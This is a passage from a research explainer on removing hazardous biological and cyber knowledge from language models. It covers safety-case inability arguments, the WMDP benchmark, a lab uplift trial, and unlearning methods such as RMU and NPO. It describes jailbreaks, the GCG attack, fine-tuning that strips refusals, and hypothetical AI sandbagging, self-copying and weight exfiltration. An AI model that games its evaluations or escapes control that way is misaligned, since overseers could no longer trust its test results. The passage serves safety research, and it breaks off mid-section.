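# Removing hazardous knowledge from AI models, and whether inability can protect against both misuse and misalignment

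## Misuse, misalignment and the argument from inability

Removing hazardous knowledge from an AI model means making it unable to help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, rather than teaching it to decline such requests. Large language models learn from enormous collections of text, some of which would materially help someone build or use a weapon. Researchers try to deal with this in two ways. Pretraining data filtering removes that text before the model learns from it. Unlearning changes the model afterwards so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, the chosen knowledge.

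Removing hazardous knowledge from an AI model could protect against both misuse, where a person uses the model to cause harm, and misalignment, where the model comes to pursue harmful aims that nobody gave it. A model that lacks the knowledge cannot pass it to a terrorist or use it for its own purposes. Safety researchers usually address the two dangers with different tools, so a single measure against both would be valuable, if it works.

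### Training and access

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another. Developers train the network by showing it examples and adjusting the weights when it gets something wrong. Everything the model has learned is stored in the weights, so there is no list of facts from which an engineer could delete the dangerous ones.

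The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages. In pretraining, the developer trains a network on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a base model with broad general knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. It can specialise a general model, for example by training it on radiological images, and it can shape behaviour by rewarding some kinds of answer and penalising others. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, so an attacker who could never pay for pretraining may still be able to afford fine-tuning.

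How much an attacker can do also depends on their access to the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people send requests through a chat application or a programming interface. The developer can then screen requests and responses, watch for suspicious use, block accounts and fix a flaw for everyone at once. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, then modify the model and run it on their own computer. The developer cannot monitor a downloaded copy, force an update on it or take it back. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would be in much the same position as someone who had downloaded an open model, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

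A developer's screening and monitoring don't protect a copy of the model that runs on someone else's machine, so any protection that goes with the copy has to be in the weights.

### Two dangers and one capability

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's research strategy, separates the dangers by who has the bad intent. In misuse, the user deliberately instructs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes. The paper's example is a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure.

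Nothing has to go wrong inside the model for this to happen. It may be following its instructions perfectly. What changes is the reach of the person giving them, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes as

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

where the left side is what the user can do with assistance, $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the user can do alone, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is the capability of the AI system, and $X$ is outside access, such as tools and information, that the two of them can use. The function is a sketch with no measured values, and it does not assume that assistance always helps. It does make clear how limited a thing knowledge removal is. Removal lowers $C_{\text{AI}}$ on one subject and leaves the user's own expertise and the outside sources as they were.

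In misalignment, the bad intent, if "intent" is the right word, belongs to the AI system. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as the system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. Their example is a system that gives confident answers that pass human checks, although it internally represents them as false. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct. The definition excludes accidents, such as an AI agent overloading a power line because it had no information about overdue maintenance. Misalignment concerns a system's propensity, or what it tends to do, whereas hazardous knowledge concerns its capability, or what it is able to do.

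Misuse and misalignment involve different adversaries, so the usual remedies differ. Against misuse, Shah and colleagues want to keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities. Against misalignment, they want better supervision during training, with monitoring and computer security as backup in case the training fails. The remedies can also conflict. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques raise the risk of misuse because they let people fit an AI's goals to their own preferences, including bad ones.

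Misuse and misalignment can cause harm through the same capabilities. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and classification of AI risks, has a single category for dangerous capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, whether through human users, misaligned systems or a failure. Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to smuggle its weights out of the company.

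### Refusing and not knowing

Most safeguards built into today's models shape how the model behaves. Developers fine-tune the model on harmless replies to harmful requests, or on pairs of replies in which the harmless one is labelled as better. The model then refuses a request for a bomb recipe, but the knowledge it would need to write one may still be in its weights.

Users can sometimes get past a model's refusals with prompts known as jailbreaks, and Shah and colleagues describe a wide variety that have worked. People who can fine-tune the model can also train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI (2025) reduced its own open-weight model gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while maintaining its ability on general benchmarks.

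One explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model's underlying capabilities very little. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of data filtering for open-weight models, opens with a passage from Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain in the model. A little more training on a related task can then restore capabilities that seemed to be gone. Shah and colleagues cite the same work when they call the effect of fine-tuning relatively shallow compared with that of pretraining.

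A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that a model never had or has really lost. This is the argument for making a model ignorant rather than training it to refuse, and it is strongest for open-weight models, where refusal is easiest to undo. Shah and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that removing a dangerous capability entirely would be ideal, but that it had so far proved technically elusive and might damage legitimate uses too much to be practical. The same biology is used for vaccine research and for weapons. Ignorance is also harder to confirm than refusal, because a model that gives a wrong answer may still have the knowledge.

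### Arguing that a system is safe

A developer who wants to rely on a model's ignorance has to persuade others that the model really lacks the hazardous knowledge and that this makes it safe enough. The usual way to do this is with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and autonomous vehicles.

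A safety case has four parts: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies the system and conditions of use that the case covers. The objectives define "safe enough", for instance that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million (a figure Buhl and colleagues use for illustration). The arguments connect the objectives to the evidence, such as test results. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer's arguments convince them otherwise. Critics of safety cases in other industries object that they can give a false sense of assurance, since an adequate case is very hard to write and review, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

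In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe four kinds of argument a developer could make that an AI system is safe. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In a control argument, the developer claims that the system could not do so under its restrictions, such as monitoring or isolation from the internet. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer grants that the system could cause a catastrophe but claims that it would not. The fourth kind, deference to credible AI advisors, is for much more powerful systems. The paper compares the first three to a diamond that is safe from a robber because he is an infant, because he is in jail, or because he does not steal.

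Inability is the easiest safety argument to be sure of, and Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to rest on it. If a model can't cause a particular harm, evaluators don't need to assess its intentions or the safeguards around it. The argument therefore seems as if it might cover both misuse and misalignment, since it hardly matters whether a user or the model itself would initiate the harm.

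### The standard inability argument

Clymer and colleagues set out the reasoning as six premises. In slightly simpler words, they are:

1. A red team (testers who play the part of the attacker) has identified the strategies that users or AI systems could follow to cause the unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted the system.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, safe stand-ins for the real thing, such that a system unable to do the tasks would be unable to carry out the strategies.
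3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after developers have fine-tuned it to succeed.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has on these tasks.
5. The system will remain unable for the whole period of deployment, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is competitive enough with real users, and with the AI systems themselves, at finding harmful strategies.

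Proxy tasks are there because nobody can responsibly test whether a model helps to make a real weapon by making one. For hazardous knowledge the proxy is often a written exam, such as the WMDP benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Clymer and colleagues illustrate the step from outcome to task with three cases:

| Unacceptable outcome | Strategy | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists develop a bioweapon with AI help | They ask a chatbot for detailed instructions | Answer more than half of a set of questions on bioweapon development correctly |
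| AI systems acquire destructive power by themselves | They earn money and copy themselves across the internet | Set up an account on an online marketplace for small jobs |
| AI systems steal the weights of more powerful, misaligned systems | They break into the developer's servers | Spot authentication weaknesses, given the relevant information |

The terrorist case is misuse, while in the other two rows the AI system itself acts. The argument has the same form in all three, but the proxy tasks require very different capabilities. A developer can at least try to remove the knowledge needed to answer questions about bioweapons, but opening an account on a website takes general competence, which customers pay for.

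Clymer and colleagues think the fourth premise, about fine-tuning, is the one researchers understand least. A model's failure on a test shows inability only if the testers tried hard enough and in the right way. They may have used too few training examples, or examples that showed one route to the answer when the model had another, or the training may have gone badly. A sufficiently advanced system might also resist the training, or do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For these reasons Clymer and colleagues want a margin of safety, in which the model also fails much easier versions of the task. GPT-2, a 2019 model far weaker than its successors, would meet this standard without much dispute.

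The fifth premise depends heavily on how people can access the model. A model that keeps learning while in use might pick up missing steps from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. Once the weights are public, anyone can train the model on the missing steps. Even if the weights stay secret, outsiders may build better scaffolding (the software around the model) and get more out of the model than the red team did.

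### Inability by design

In its ordinary form, the inability argument relies on tests showing that a model is too weak to be dangerous, and such results become less likely with each generation. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments strong on how soon developers could make them and how much confidence they could give, but weak on how far they extend to more capable systems. They reason that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. Shah and colleagues considered an inability argument appropriate for misalignment in the models of early 2025, but warned that it "may stop applying soon".

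Knowledge removal would produce the inability on purpose, so a model could keep improving at everything else while staying ignorant of one subject. Clymer and colleagues rate the scalability of unlearning as strong because some harmful strategies need specific facts however capable the system is. But they list unlearning and data filtering under control, not inability. In their version, developers keep testing whether the system has relearned the erased facts, and if it has, they reset its memory or erase the facts again. Developers cannot do this to copies of an open-weight model that other people hold, so the removal would have to satisfy the full inability argument, including the premise that the model stays unable while strangers modify it.

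They also argue that erasure by itself can provide at most weak to moderate evidence, because many ways around a safeguard require no particular facts. For example, an AI system might persuade a person to help it, and training away the skills behind persuasion could damage its general reasoning.

Once the hazardous knowledge is gone, a single argument from inability might cover both the malicious user and the misaligned model. Shah and colleagues include inability among their safety arguments for both misuse and misalignment, and would support it with the same kind of capability test in each case. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which deals with AI systems that covertly pursue misaligned aims, separates inability to scheme from inability to cause harm, and deleting weapons knowledge mainly supports the second claim. The two threats also challenge different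 premises. A malicious user can bring in documents, other experts and, with open weights, new training data, so the model may not stay ignorant. A misaligned model can still use its general skills, and it may have a reason to fail the capability test on purpose.

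## How hazardous knowledge is measured

A written exam containing real weapons instructions would be dangerous to publish, but if it stays private, outside researchers can't use it to compare removal methods. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the tests in use at the time as private, mostly manual and limited to a few specific routes to harm, so a model that did badly on them might still help with other routes. The paper introduced a public exam, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which covers material close to the dangerous knowledge without containing it. Researchers now widely use it to test safeguards.

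### Building the benchmark

WMDP contains 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would need to take, and then wrote questions an attacker might face along the way. In biology the steps run from the first idea to the release of an agent, and the writers concentrated on agents that spread between people. In cybersecurity the steps run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a compromised machine. The writers gave most weight there to finding vulnerabilities and turning them into working attacks, which is often the hardest part.

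Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard, from general science at the bottom to weapons instructions at the top. WMDP's questions come from the middle level, which includes expert virology and the reverse engineering of software. Each question covers a precursor, a component or a neighbour of something more dangerous. For example, a cyberweapon needs several components, so a model that knows nothing about them should struggle to produce the weapon. This reasoning is weaker for neighbours, because a model that lacks one fact may still know the more dangerous fact related to it, unless the two usually occur in the same texts.

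At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. The team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two further experts reviewed each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. Outside lawyers then helped the team check the questions against US export controls.

*The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the benchmark, reports 4,157 questions, while the later version of the paper reports 3,668. All WMDP figures here refer to the smaller set, which has 1,273 biology questions.

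The usual scoring procedure gives the model a question with four options and takes whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability under the model. The model cannot decline to answer, so this procedure separates ignorance from refusal better than a chat would.

### Scoring a removal

A model that knows nothing will still get about 25% of four-choice questions right by luck. Raw accuracy therefore understates how much a removal method has achieved. The chance-corrected score fixes this by counting only the part above 25%:

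$$S = \frac{A - 25}{A_0 - 25}$$

Here $A_0$ is the model's accuracy before removal and $A$ is its accuracy afterwards, both in per cent. A score of 1 means accuracy has not changed, and a score of 0 means the model does no better than chance.

Li and colleagues applied the unlearning method they published with the benchmark to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, and its accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the share of above-chance accuracy that remained was (31.2 − 25) / (63.7 − 25), or 6.2 / 38.7, which is about 0.16. By this measure, unlearning removed 84% of what the model could do beyond guessing, although raw accuracy only roughly halved.

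Developers use the same kind of correction. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering the pretraining data of Anthropic's own models cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the random baseline, which corresponds to a corrected score of 0.67. If Zephyr had lost the same share of its above-chance biology score, it would have ended at about 51%.

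The correction becomes unstable when the model's starting score is low. Zephyr started at only 44.0% on the cybersecurity questions, 19 points above chance, so each point of random variation changes its corrected score by about 0.05.

A WMDP score near 25%, the result of random guessing, could also come from a model that no longer works at all. Researchers therefore test general ability alongside WMDP, most often with MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics. In their study of data filtering, O'Brien and colleagues split MMLU into two parts. They used 53 subjects with no close connection to biology to look for general damage, and high-school and college biology to check whether filtering had also removed harmless biology knowledge. They left out MMLU's virology questions because these overlap heavily with WMDP.

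### Guessing from the options

The 25% baseline assumes that a model without the knowledge guesses at random. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option, without reading the question, gets 46% of the biology questions right. Measured against Zephyr's original accuracy, that rule would have a corrected score of 0.54.

Language models can also exploit such patterns. O'Brien and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B the answer options without the questions, and the models still chose the right answer 50% to 55% of the time. Llama 3.3, which scored highest, probably hadn't memorized the benchmark, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

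O'Brien and colleagues made two repaired versions of the biology exam:

- **Robust subset (868 questions).** They removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone. The subtraction leaves the three models at roughly 27% to 34% on the remaining questions, close to chance, although these are the same models that determined which questions to remove.
- **Cloze subset (1,076 questions).** The model never sees the options together. The researchers attach each option to the question in turn, compute how probable the model finds that text as an answer, correct for length, and count the most probable one as the model's choice. They left out 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as one whose fourth option is "Both A and C".

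Some of the discarded questions probably tested real knowledge. In one example from O'Brien and colleagues, the answer choices are four statements about a viral enzyme, and a virology student could pick the true one without seeing the question. On the 405 discarded questions, their unfiltered model scored 73.3%, and a model trained on strictly filtered data scored 49.1%. If those questions measured only test-taking skill, the two models should have scored about the same. Unfamiliarity with the exam format doesn't seem to explain the difference, because extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of an unfiltered and a filtered model by only about two points each on the robust subset.

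The choice of subset can change which method looks better. O'Brien and colleagues compared a strict filter with a looser one:

| Model | All 1,273 questions | Corrected score | Robust subset | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 1.00 | 43.2% | 1.00 |
| Strict filter | 39.9% | 0.54 | 34.7% | 0.53 |
| Looser filter | 41.2% | 0.58 | 33.9% | 0.49 |

The strict filter does better on the full set and slightly worse on the robust subset, but the difference on the subset is about seven questions out of 868, too small to rank the filters. Both filters removed around half of the above-chance score on both sets, so the finding that filtering works doesn't depend on the shortcuts.

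Shortcuts can also make exam scores misleading about what a model learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on deliberately false biology, expecting their WMDP scores to fall, but the scores often rose. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. Taken at face value, the higher scores would mean that the models had learned something dangerous from false text.

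### What a low score implies

Li and colleagues claim that a model with a low WMDP score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. Shortcuts don't weaken this inference much, because they mostly raise scores. A model that scores near 25%, the score expected from random guessing, has done poorly even with any help from shortcuts.

The claim depends on WMDP being a proxy for knowledge more dangerous than anything in it. Li and colleagues tested this with 122 biology questions they had withheld because experts considered them too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on these questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. Unlearning used material related to the public questions, but it also removed the withheld knowledge.

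This evidence is good but limited. It covers one small model, one unlearning method and only biology. With 122 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The withheld questions also came from the same writing process as the public ones, so they may well share the same shortcuts, which could explain some of the agreement.

A model can also score low despite having knowledge that it doesn't use in its answers. Li and colleagues looked for such knowledge with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to predict the right answer. The probe did only slightly better than chance on their unlearned models. This makes it less likely that the knowledge was only superficially hidden, but such a probe detects only information stored in a simple form. The standard inability argument requires stronger evidence that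 the model still fails after developers have fine-tuned it to succeed.

WMDP is also a closed-book test. It measures the knowledge stored in a model's weights, and a model that fails it may do well when given the right document. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers to a separate set of biology questions, and the models answered well. A low score is therefore much weaker evidence about a model with a search engine than about the model alone.

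### From exam answers to the laboratory

A high score alone is even weaker evidence. Li and colleagues point out that a model may know many separate facts and still be unable to combine them into the sequence of steps that leads to a weapon. Building the weapon also requires someone to carry out those steps.

In 2024 the open-weight model Yi-34B already answered 75.3% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that, by mid-2025, leading models were beating human experts on harder tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. WMDP is still useful for measuring how much knowledge a removal method takes away, but it is probably no longer much use for comparing how dangerous the strongest models are.

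Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial from June to August 2025 to test whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. A statistician then randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, once it came out in August, GPT-5. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions.

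The participants attempted five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing particles of a viral vector. Participants knew the goal of each task but received no protocols and no training except in safety. They had to pick their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

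| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Succeeded at cell culture, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the models did not significantly change how many people completed the core sequence, which was the main outcome registered in advance. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and its result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it two and a half times.

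There are signs of a modest benefit. Participants with the models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that the models would raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and its upper end is 2.62, so a more than 2.6-fold effect on novices is unlikely under these conditions.

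The chat records suggest why the models' strong exam results did not fully carry over to lab work. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for DNA assembly the models often supplied wrong sequences and reagents, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

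Participants in the trial didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than the real procedures, so success would not show that someone could complete the whole process alone. But the trial may also understate how much AI can help, because every model in it dates from August 2025 or earlier and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems released since the trial make fewer of the sequence errors that held participants back, and they advise against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

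## Unlearning after a model is trained

Li and colleagues gave the finished model Zephyr-7B a short round of extra training so that it would process hazardous text badly and ordinary text as before. Its score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, then fell most of the way to chance. This kind of unlearning costs far less than building a new model.

Computer scientists first worked on unlearning because of privacy laws, and most early methods erased particular records or facts. Removing weapons knowledge means erasing a whole subject, and nobody has a full list of the texts a model learned it from. Researchers therefore use two samples of text: a forget set, whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, whose content it should keep.

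### Scrambling the activations

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called its activations. Dozens of layers revise these numbers in turn, and the last layer produces probabilities for the next token. Li and colleagues' method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), corrupts the activations at one layer whenever the text is hazardous, so that later layers receive little useful information.

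The method starts with two copies of the model, one frozen and one that training will change. The researchers pick a layer and draw a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, a vector of length one that stays fixed throughout. Each token $t$ has activations $h(t)$ at that layer in the changing copy and $h_0(t)$ in the frozen copy. The forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2\right]$$

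where $L_x$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$ and $c$ sets how long the target vector is. Training lowers this loss by moving the activations of hazardous text towards $c\,\mathbf{u}$. The target is the same for every token, whatever the text. If the loss ever reached zero, the layer would pass on identical numbers for every hazardous sentence.

The retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were:

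$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

Training minimises the weighted sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

in which a larger $\alpha$ protects ordinary text more strongly. Li and colleagues found it enough to compute the loss at one layer and to change the weights of only that layer and the two before it. To remove two subjects, they alternate between biology and cybersecurity updates. They did not try to remove chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

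The biology forget set consists of the research papers used to write the WMDP questions. The cybersecurity forget set consists of GitHub passages that another language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for offensive cybersecurity content. The training never uses the WMDP questions, but the biology papers are so close to them that the drop in score may overstate how well the forgetting extends to other biology texts.

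The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also built retain sets of harmless biology and computing text, but RMU worked better when the retain set had little in common with the forget set, because training on similar material restored some of the removed knowledge. As a result, the loss doesn't specifically preserve the model's knowledge of harmless virology.

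### From CUT to RMU

The first version of the WMDP paper described a slightly different method, CUT. CUT computed its direction, rather than choosing one at random, by taking the model's activations when prompted to act as a novice in a hazardous topic and subtracting its activations when prompted to act as an expert. Moving activations along this direction should make the model represent the topic as a beginner would.

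Li and colleagues later replaced this direction with a random one. They came to think that the particular direction matters little, and that unlearning works by making the activations on hazardous text too large for later layers to process.

The choice of direction does affect the model's other behaviour, as Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond forgetting*. In their variant of the method, the target is the old activation plus a chosen vector. On Zephyr-7B, a random vector and a vector associated with truthfulness cut accuracy on WMDP from 54.4% to 25.6% and 28.2% respectively. The truthfulness vector also raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions from 39.0% to 44.9%, while the random vector left it almost unchanged. A vector pointing from negative to positive sentiment cut the share of negative film reviews that the model correctly recognised from 82.5%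 to 43.9%.

A random direction is less likely to bring such behaviour with it. Dang and colleagues prove that in a space with many dimensions, a direction drawn uniformly at random is almost certainly close to perpendicular to any given concept. With 4,096 dimensions, their bound gives at least a 98% chance that the cosine of the angle between them is within 0.05 of zero. Li and colleagues draw only positive entries for RMU's vector, so the bound does not strictly apply to it.

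### Scores and side effects

Li and colleagues compared RMU with three older methods on Zephyr-7B and then applied it to larger models. MT-Bench measures conversational ability by having GPT-4 grade the model's replies out of 10.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 58.1% | 7.33 | 63.7% | 44.0% |
| Zephyr-7B after LLMU | 44.7% | 1.00 | 59.5% | 39.5% |
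| Zephyr-7B after SCRUB | 51.2% | 1.43 | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Zephyr-7B after SSD | 40.7% | 5.48 | 50.2% | 35.0% |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 57.1% | 7.10 | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Yi-34B | 72.6% | 7.65 | 75.3% | 49.7% |
| Yi-34B after RMU | 70.6% | 7.59 | 30.7% | 29.0% |

Yi-34B kept about 11% of its above-chance biology score and lost two points on MMLU. The three older methods removed less and damaged Zephyr's general ability much more, but they were weak baselines. SCRUB and SSD came from image classification, and earlier work had shown that SCRUB does badly without most of the training examples that taught the unwanted material.

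Later tests found larger side effects. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi et al., 2026) retested the Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had released. Its WMDP and MMLU scores were similar to those first reported, but its MT-Bench score was about half a point below the model's score before unlearning, roughly twice the loss Li and colleagues had found. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu et al., 2026) applied RMU to the newer Llama-3.1-8B. Its MMLU score fell from 65.1% to 52.8% after unlearning cybersecurity and to 45.5% after unlearning biology.

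The larger loss may come from the different model, retain set or settings. It can be avoided while still removing the subject. When Xiao and colleagues combined RMU with a technique that removes the most heavily used directions from each weight update, MMLU stayed at about 64% in both cases, and accuracy on the removed subject still fell to about 28%.

An average over 57 subjects can also hide serious damage to one of them. Li and colleagues' results for CUT, measured on the exam's first release, show where the damage fell:

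| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Zephyr-7B after CUT | Yi-34B | Yi-34B after CUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 65.3% | 64.6% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| All subjects | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

Both models ended up scoring close to chance on virology, which includes material that any medical student learns. If every subject counted equally, Zephyr's 29.5-point fall in virology would lower the overall average by only half a point. RMU has the same weakness. Li and colleagues report that it preserves accuracy in college biology and college computer science but sharply reduces it in virology and computer security.

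Unlearning was similarly imprecise on harmless subjects. When Li and colleagues used CUT to remove economics from Zephyr-7B, accuracy in econometrics fell from 45.6% to 36.8%. When they removed international and professional law, accuracy in jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. Removing physics was more precise, lowering accuracy in mathematics by only about one percentage point.

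The damage matters most in cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Li and colleagues think biology is better suited to unlearning because some of its hazardous knowledge, such as the history of bioweapons programmes, has little use in defence. They also suggest that a developer could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. The developer would then have to verify those users' identities, and the original model would still exist.

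### The robustness evidence of 2024

Li and colleagues tried two ways to recover the lost knowledge. One was linear probes, which did little better than guessing at every layer of the unlearned models.

The other test was an attack called GCG. It adds a short string of tokens to a request and changes the string step by step until the model is likely to begin its reply with a chosen phrase. Li and colleagues took one biology question and one cybersecurity question that the original Yi-34B refused to answer. GCG overcame the refusals in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a single high-end chip.

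This was encouraging in 2024, but two prompts is a very small sample, and one failed attack doesn't rule out others. GCG follows the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output. If RMU made those gradients uninformative, the search could fail while the knowledge remained. Neither test changed the model's weights, so the results are relevant to closed models that attackers can only prompt. For that setting, Li and colleagues assumed that a developer could apply unlearning as the last step before release. They stated that it did not protect open-weight models against further training.

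### Lowering the probability of hazardous text

Gradient ascent is older and simpler than RMU. Ordinary training raises the probability that a model gives to its training text, and gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set. If $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to text $x$, the method minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

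Gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of the text to be forgotten, and a logarithm has no lower limit. Making a sentence a thousand times less likely always reduces the loss by the same amount, even if the model would already never produce it. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) name this as a main reason gradient ascent ruins models, since the updates keep damaging shared knowledge long after the model has lost what was in the forget set. LLMU, which builds on gradient ascent, left Zephyr with an MT-Bench score of 1.00.

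Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows the process down. It treats the forget set as replies that a user dislikes and compares the current probability with the original one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$. With $r = \pi_\theta(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$, the loss that Xiao and colleagues give for NPO simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

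where $\beta$ is a setting that controls how fast the pressure fades. Differentiating shows that NPO makes the same update as gradient ascent, multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. The multiplier is 1 at the start. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to 0.18 once a text is ten times less likely than it was, and to 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely.

The multiplier never quite reaches zero, but BLADE, a method from Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, has a definite stopping point. It makes the model uncertain about each next token of the forget set and drops a token from the update once the model's uncertainty about it passes a threshold. BLADE also alternates between repairing the model on the retain set and forgetting a little more. It beat the strongest rival methods on average in tests with invented authors, books and private information, but those tests did not include hazardous science.

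### Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training

Circuit breaking, introduced in 2024, works on activations as RMU does, but has no fixed target. Its purpose is to interrupt a model that has begun to produce a harmful reply. Training uses examples of such replies and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{break}} = \max\left(0,\ \cos\left(h(t),\, h_0(t)\right)\right)$$

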